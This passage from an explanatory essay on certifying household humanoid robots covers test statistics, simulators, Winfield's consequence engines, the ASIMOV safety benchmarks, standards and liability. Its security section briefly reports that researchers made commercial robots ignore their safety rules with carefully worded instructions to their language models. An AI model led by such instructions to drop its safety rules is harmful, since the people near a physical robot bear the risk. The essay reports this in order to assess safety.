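These calculations are valid only if the tests resemble the robot's future work. Airliners of the same type are nearly identical, and trained crews fly them between similar runways. Homes vary much more. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, lists difficulties described by Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, including children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. iMerit may benefit if robot makers think they need more data, but the list is hard to dispute. Millions of safe movements in tidy show homes would be weak evidence that a robot is safe in a house where a toddler crawls between its feet.

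Trust in a robot is easier to justify in a workplace than in a home, because an employer can mark out an area for the robot, train the staff and keep the public away. A home may have a two-year-old who cannot be trained and visitors who have never seen a robot.

A good record at one chore may not carry over to another. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) lists results that Google published in July for a humanoid robot. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but in only 36% of attempts to screw one in with the same hands. A useful certificate would therefore have to name the chores it covers.

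The software also changes, and an update to a neural network can affect its behaviour in any situation. Strictly speaking, the count of safe movements therefore starts again after each update. According to Utomo, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model that plans tasks for robots, in April 2026. Google released a successor in July and scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August, too soon for a single robot to complete a 300-day test of the model.

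Aircraft also change, but regulators have to approve important modifications. Regulators could similarly require robot makers to repeat a standard set of tests on each update and try it in a few homes before releasing it widely. This would catch many faults, but probably not new kinds that the standard tests don't cover.

### Predicting cases that nobody has tested

A good model of the robot and its surroundings could greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a robot can injure a child with a glass only by dropping it while the child is underneath. Testers might show that the robot drops fewer than one in 1,000 of the glasses it carries, and that a child is underneath fewer than one in 1,000 times that it carries a glass. Each claim needs about 3,000 trials. If the two events are independent, the chance of both happening is below one in a million. A few thousand trials can then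 support a bound that would take about 3 million to test directly.

However, the events may not be independent. A child who runs under the robot's arm may bump it and make it drop the glass. In the worst case, every dropped glass falls on a child, and the risk is one in 1,000. Testers would have to check that they have the causes right before relying on the calculation. Explanatory models can therefore help justify trust even if only the engineers have them.

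Simulators can also predict untested cases. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, used a video generator as the simulator. It predicts what a robot's cameras will see from their first images and the robot's planned movements. The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of the robot's control network and correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause more trouble than an unfamiliar background. The team also found unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to the images, and then reproduced it with the real robot.

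But the predicted success rates were too low, and a certificate needs to know how often a robot fails, not just which of two robots fails more. Badithela and colleagues correct this kind of error by running some trials both in simulation and in reality. Their estimate is

average simulated score + average (real score − simulated score),

where the second average covers only the paired trials. For example, if a robot scores 70% in 1,000 simulated kitchens, and it does 8 points better in reality than in simulation in 60 paired trials, the estimate is 78%.

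In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, this saved 20% to 25% of the real trials, but none when the simulated and real results were uncorrelated. Even a 25% saving is far below the more than 99% needed to replace 3 million trials with a few thousand.

Rare accidents are a harder problem, because 60 paired trials will probably not include any. Testers would need other evidence that the simulator predicts such accidents. They could check that it includes causes of accidents, such as wet glass and sudden movements by children, and that its simulated homes resemble real ones. They could also test whether it reproduces past accidents.

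### Winfield's simulating robots

A robot can also run a simulator itself. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and his colleagues built small robots with a simulator they call a *consequence engine*. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the engine simulated about 30 possible actions every half second, each covering about 70 cm of movement, and blocked those with bad consequences. These could be unsafe outcomes or violations of a standard such as ISO 13482. The engine ran alongside the robot's ordinary controller, so inspectors could in principle test it separately.

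*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot had to travel down a corridor past five other robots that stood in for people. Its simulation engine modelled the others as going straight unless something was in their way. The robot took a slightly longer route than one that only reacted to what was near it, but none of the others came within its safety distance.

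Another experiment, reported in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), tested whether the robot would protect someone else. A second robot played a person heading for a hole. The first robot's rule was to choose the safest action for the person whenever its actions affected the person's safety. It left its own path and intercepted the "person" every time.

Winfield then added a second "person". In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. There was time to save at least one, but the robot sometimes started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither. Nothing in its rule favoured finishing a rescue it had begun. The robot needed a good way of choosing between actions as well as good predictions.

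The predictions could also be wrong. When two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each predicted that the other would go straight. In one of five runs, both turned into each other's path and moved from side to side, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past.

These were very simple worlds. The hole was only a marked area, and the experimenters told the robot where it was. The simulator ran on a laptop connected to the robot by WiFi. Elektor, an electronics magazine, quotes Winfield as saying that the method works if the robot can sense the world well enough and model it accurately. A kitchen robot would have to sense and model wet glasses, loose shelves and children.

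The method does help with explanation. If the robot turns because its simulation predicted that a person would fall, reporting that prediction faithfully explains the turn. The engine does not model why the person was walking towards the hole, but the robot can prevent the fall without that information.

### Tests of physical common sense

A slow, gentle robot can still serve peanuts to someone who is allergic to them or leave a soft toy on a hot stove. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use the term *semantic safety* for avoiding such dangers. They created a set of tests for it called ASIMOV.

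Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, describe a second version in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They based many of the scenes on reports from American hospitals and tested the leading models of September 2025.

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the most likely injury | 319 written scenes | Three leading models averaged 92.3% |
| Judge how an action would affect the risk | The same scenes | The top models scored 74% |
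| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 generated videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second in 56% of them |
| Point only to objects that a particular robot can safely handle | 164 images | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising danger in a written scene than at applying a robot's physical limits to a picture. In one example, Jindal and colleagues told a model that its gripper must not touch anything hot from friction, and asked it to point to objects that were safe to touch. The model correctly wrote in its reasoning that a smoking rope was something to avoid, but it misread the request and pointed to the rope.

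Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 examples. Each example included reasoning that listed every object and whether it met the rule, followed by the answer. The trained model broke the rules less often than any of the other major models they tested. This suggests that explicit reasoning can make a robot safer, at least when it has a suitable form.

Newer models do better on similar tests. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report progress in following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. Utomo gives the scores:

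| Model | Following safety instructions | Human proximity (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google does not call these ASIMOV scores in its announcement, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Still, ER 2 made far fewer mistakes than the version released about three months earlier.

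Scores like these are still far below the reliability needed around children. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that an earlier model's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card for the newest version, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, this rules out much unsupervised housework.

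Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether a model refuses unsafe actions, can tell whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, considers this test necessary but not sufficient, because it does not settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. For example, a model could pass the test and still run on a robot whose arm is too strong for a house with small children.

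### The rules in December 2026

The rules for robots mostly concern physical safety, and few require explanations. The ISO standards and IEEE 7001 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, while the two EU regulations are law.

| Rule | Status | Limits, stopping and logs | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, for personal care robots | 2014 edition, with a revision under way | Risk assessment, safe stopping, control of speed and force | None |
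| ISO 10218, for industrial robots | 2025 edition | Safe stopping, limits on force and pressure | None |
| ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance | Draft | Hazards of robots that can fall over | None in its published scope |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A defined task and space, logs of safety software and decisions | What the machine will do and why, in some cases |
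| EU AI Act | Law since 2024, but its duties for high-risk AI in products do not apply yet | Event logs, a way for people to intervene or stop the system | Information that helps professional users interpret its output |
| IEEE 7001, on transparency | Published standard | Recordings for accident investigators | Answers to users' questions, at the higher levels |

ISO 13482 is the most relevant standard for a household robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed revision covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses. But the revision sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together, and the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee considers this a problem. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM complains more broadly in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards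 overlook balance, emotional influence and untrained users, all of which matter in a home.

ISO 10218 is stricter about contact. According to the website Humanoid Liability, its 2025 edition includes the force and pressure limits from an earlier specification for robots that work beside people, but BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard does not cover the risks of a robot moving around.

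ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap for legged robots in workplaces. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safer, but it can make a humanoid fall on somebody. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft. It excludes household robots, and ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots outside industry. According to the components company Novanta, work on the draft began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, so the standard may not appear until 2028. The trade site Robot Today reports that China already has a national standard for humanoids.

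The Machinery Regulation comes closest to thesis 4. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. Manufacturers may argue that this does not cover a neural network that stopped learning before they sold it. The regulation also does not explicitly require the explanation to be faithful, so a machine that gives a plausible but false reason might comply.

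The AI Act is less help to families. Its duties for high-risk AI in products were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. The Act's requirement that people be able to interpret a system's output is meant for professional users rather than families. Its separate right to an explanation covers decisions that seriously affect people in listed areas, such as credit, and would not normally cover a robot's decision about where to put the glasses.

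A group led by Winfield wrote IEEE 7001, which sets several levels of transparency for different audiences. For users, a low level requires only basic information such as a manual. At higher levels, a robot must be able to explain what it has just done, and then to answer questions about what it would do in a particular situation. A robot with a consequence engine could answer those questions by simulating the situation.

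### Privacy, security and liability

A family can have reason to distrust a robot that never injures anyone, because it carries cameras through every room and remote operators, such as NEO's, may look through them. Utomo reports that Google requires developers who use its robotics models to notify identifiable people near the robot and get their consent, and asks the developers to blur faces. Notice and consent are harder to manage in a home than in a laboratory, because the robot may be filming a guest before anyone has mentioned it. A family needs to know what recordings leave the house, who can see them and when the company deletes them. A cover over the camera is better than the robot's own assurances, which are weak evidence about any of this.

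Security also affects how far test results can be trusted. Sermanet and colleagues note that researchers have made commercial robots ignore their safety rules by giving the robots' language models carefully worded instructions. Three million safe movements offer little assurance against such attacks, because the calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, whereas an attacker searches for an instruction that causes one. Robot Today finds that all the frameworks it compares now treat cybersecurity as part of physical safety. Makers have to send out updates to fix weaknesses, but every update makes the earlier safety tests less informative.

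Liability rules determine who pays when a robot causes harm. Google's developer documentation, quoted by Utomo, makes users responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. Such terms do not necessarily decide what an injured visitor can claim. A new EU directive on product liability covers software as well as hardware, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

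Logs are important because the cause of an accident might be the robot's software, a remote operator, an intruder or the owner's instructions. A protected log could show who was controlling the robot and which software version it was running. A court would have good reason to prefer such a log to an explanation the robot produced afterwards.
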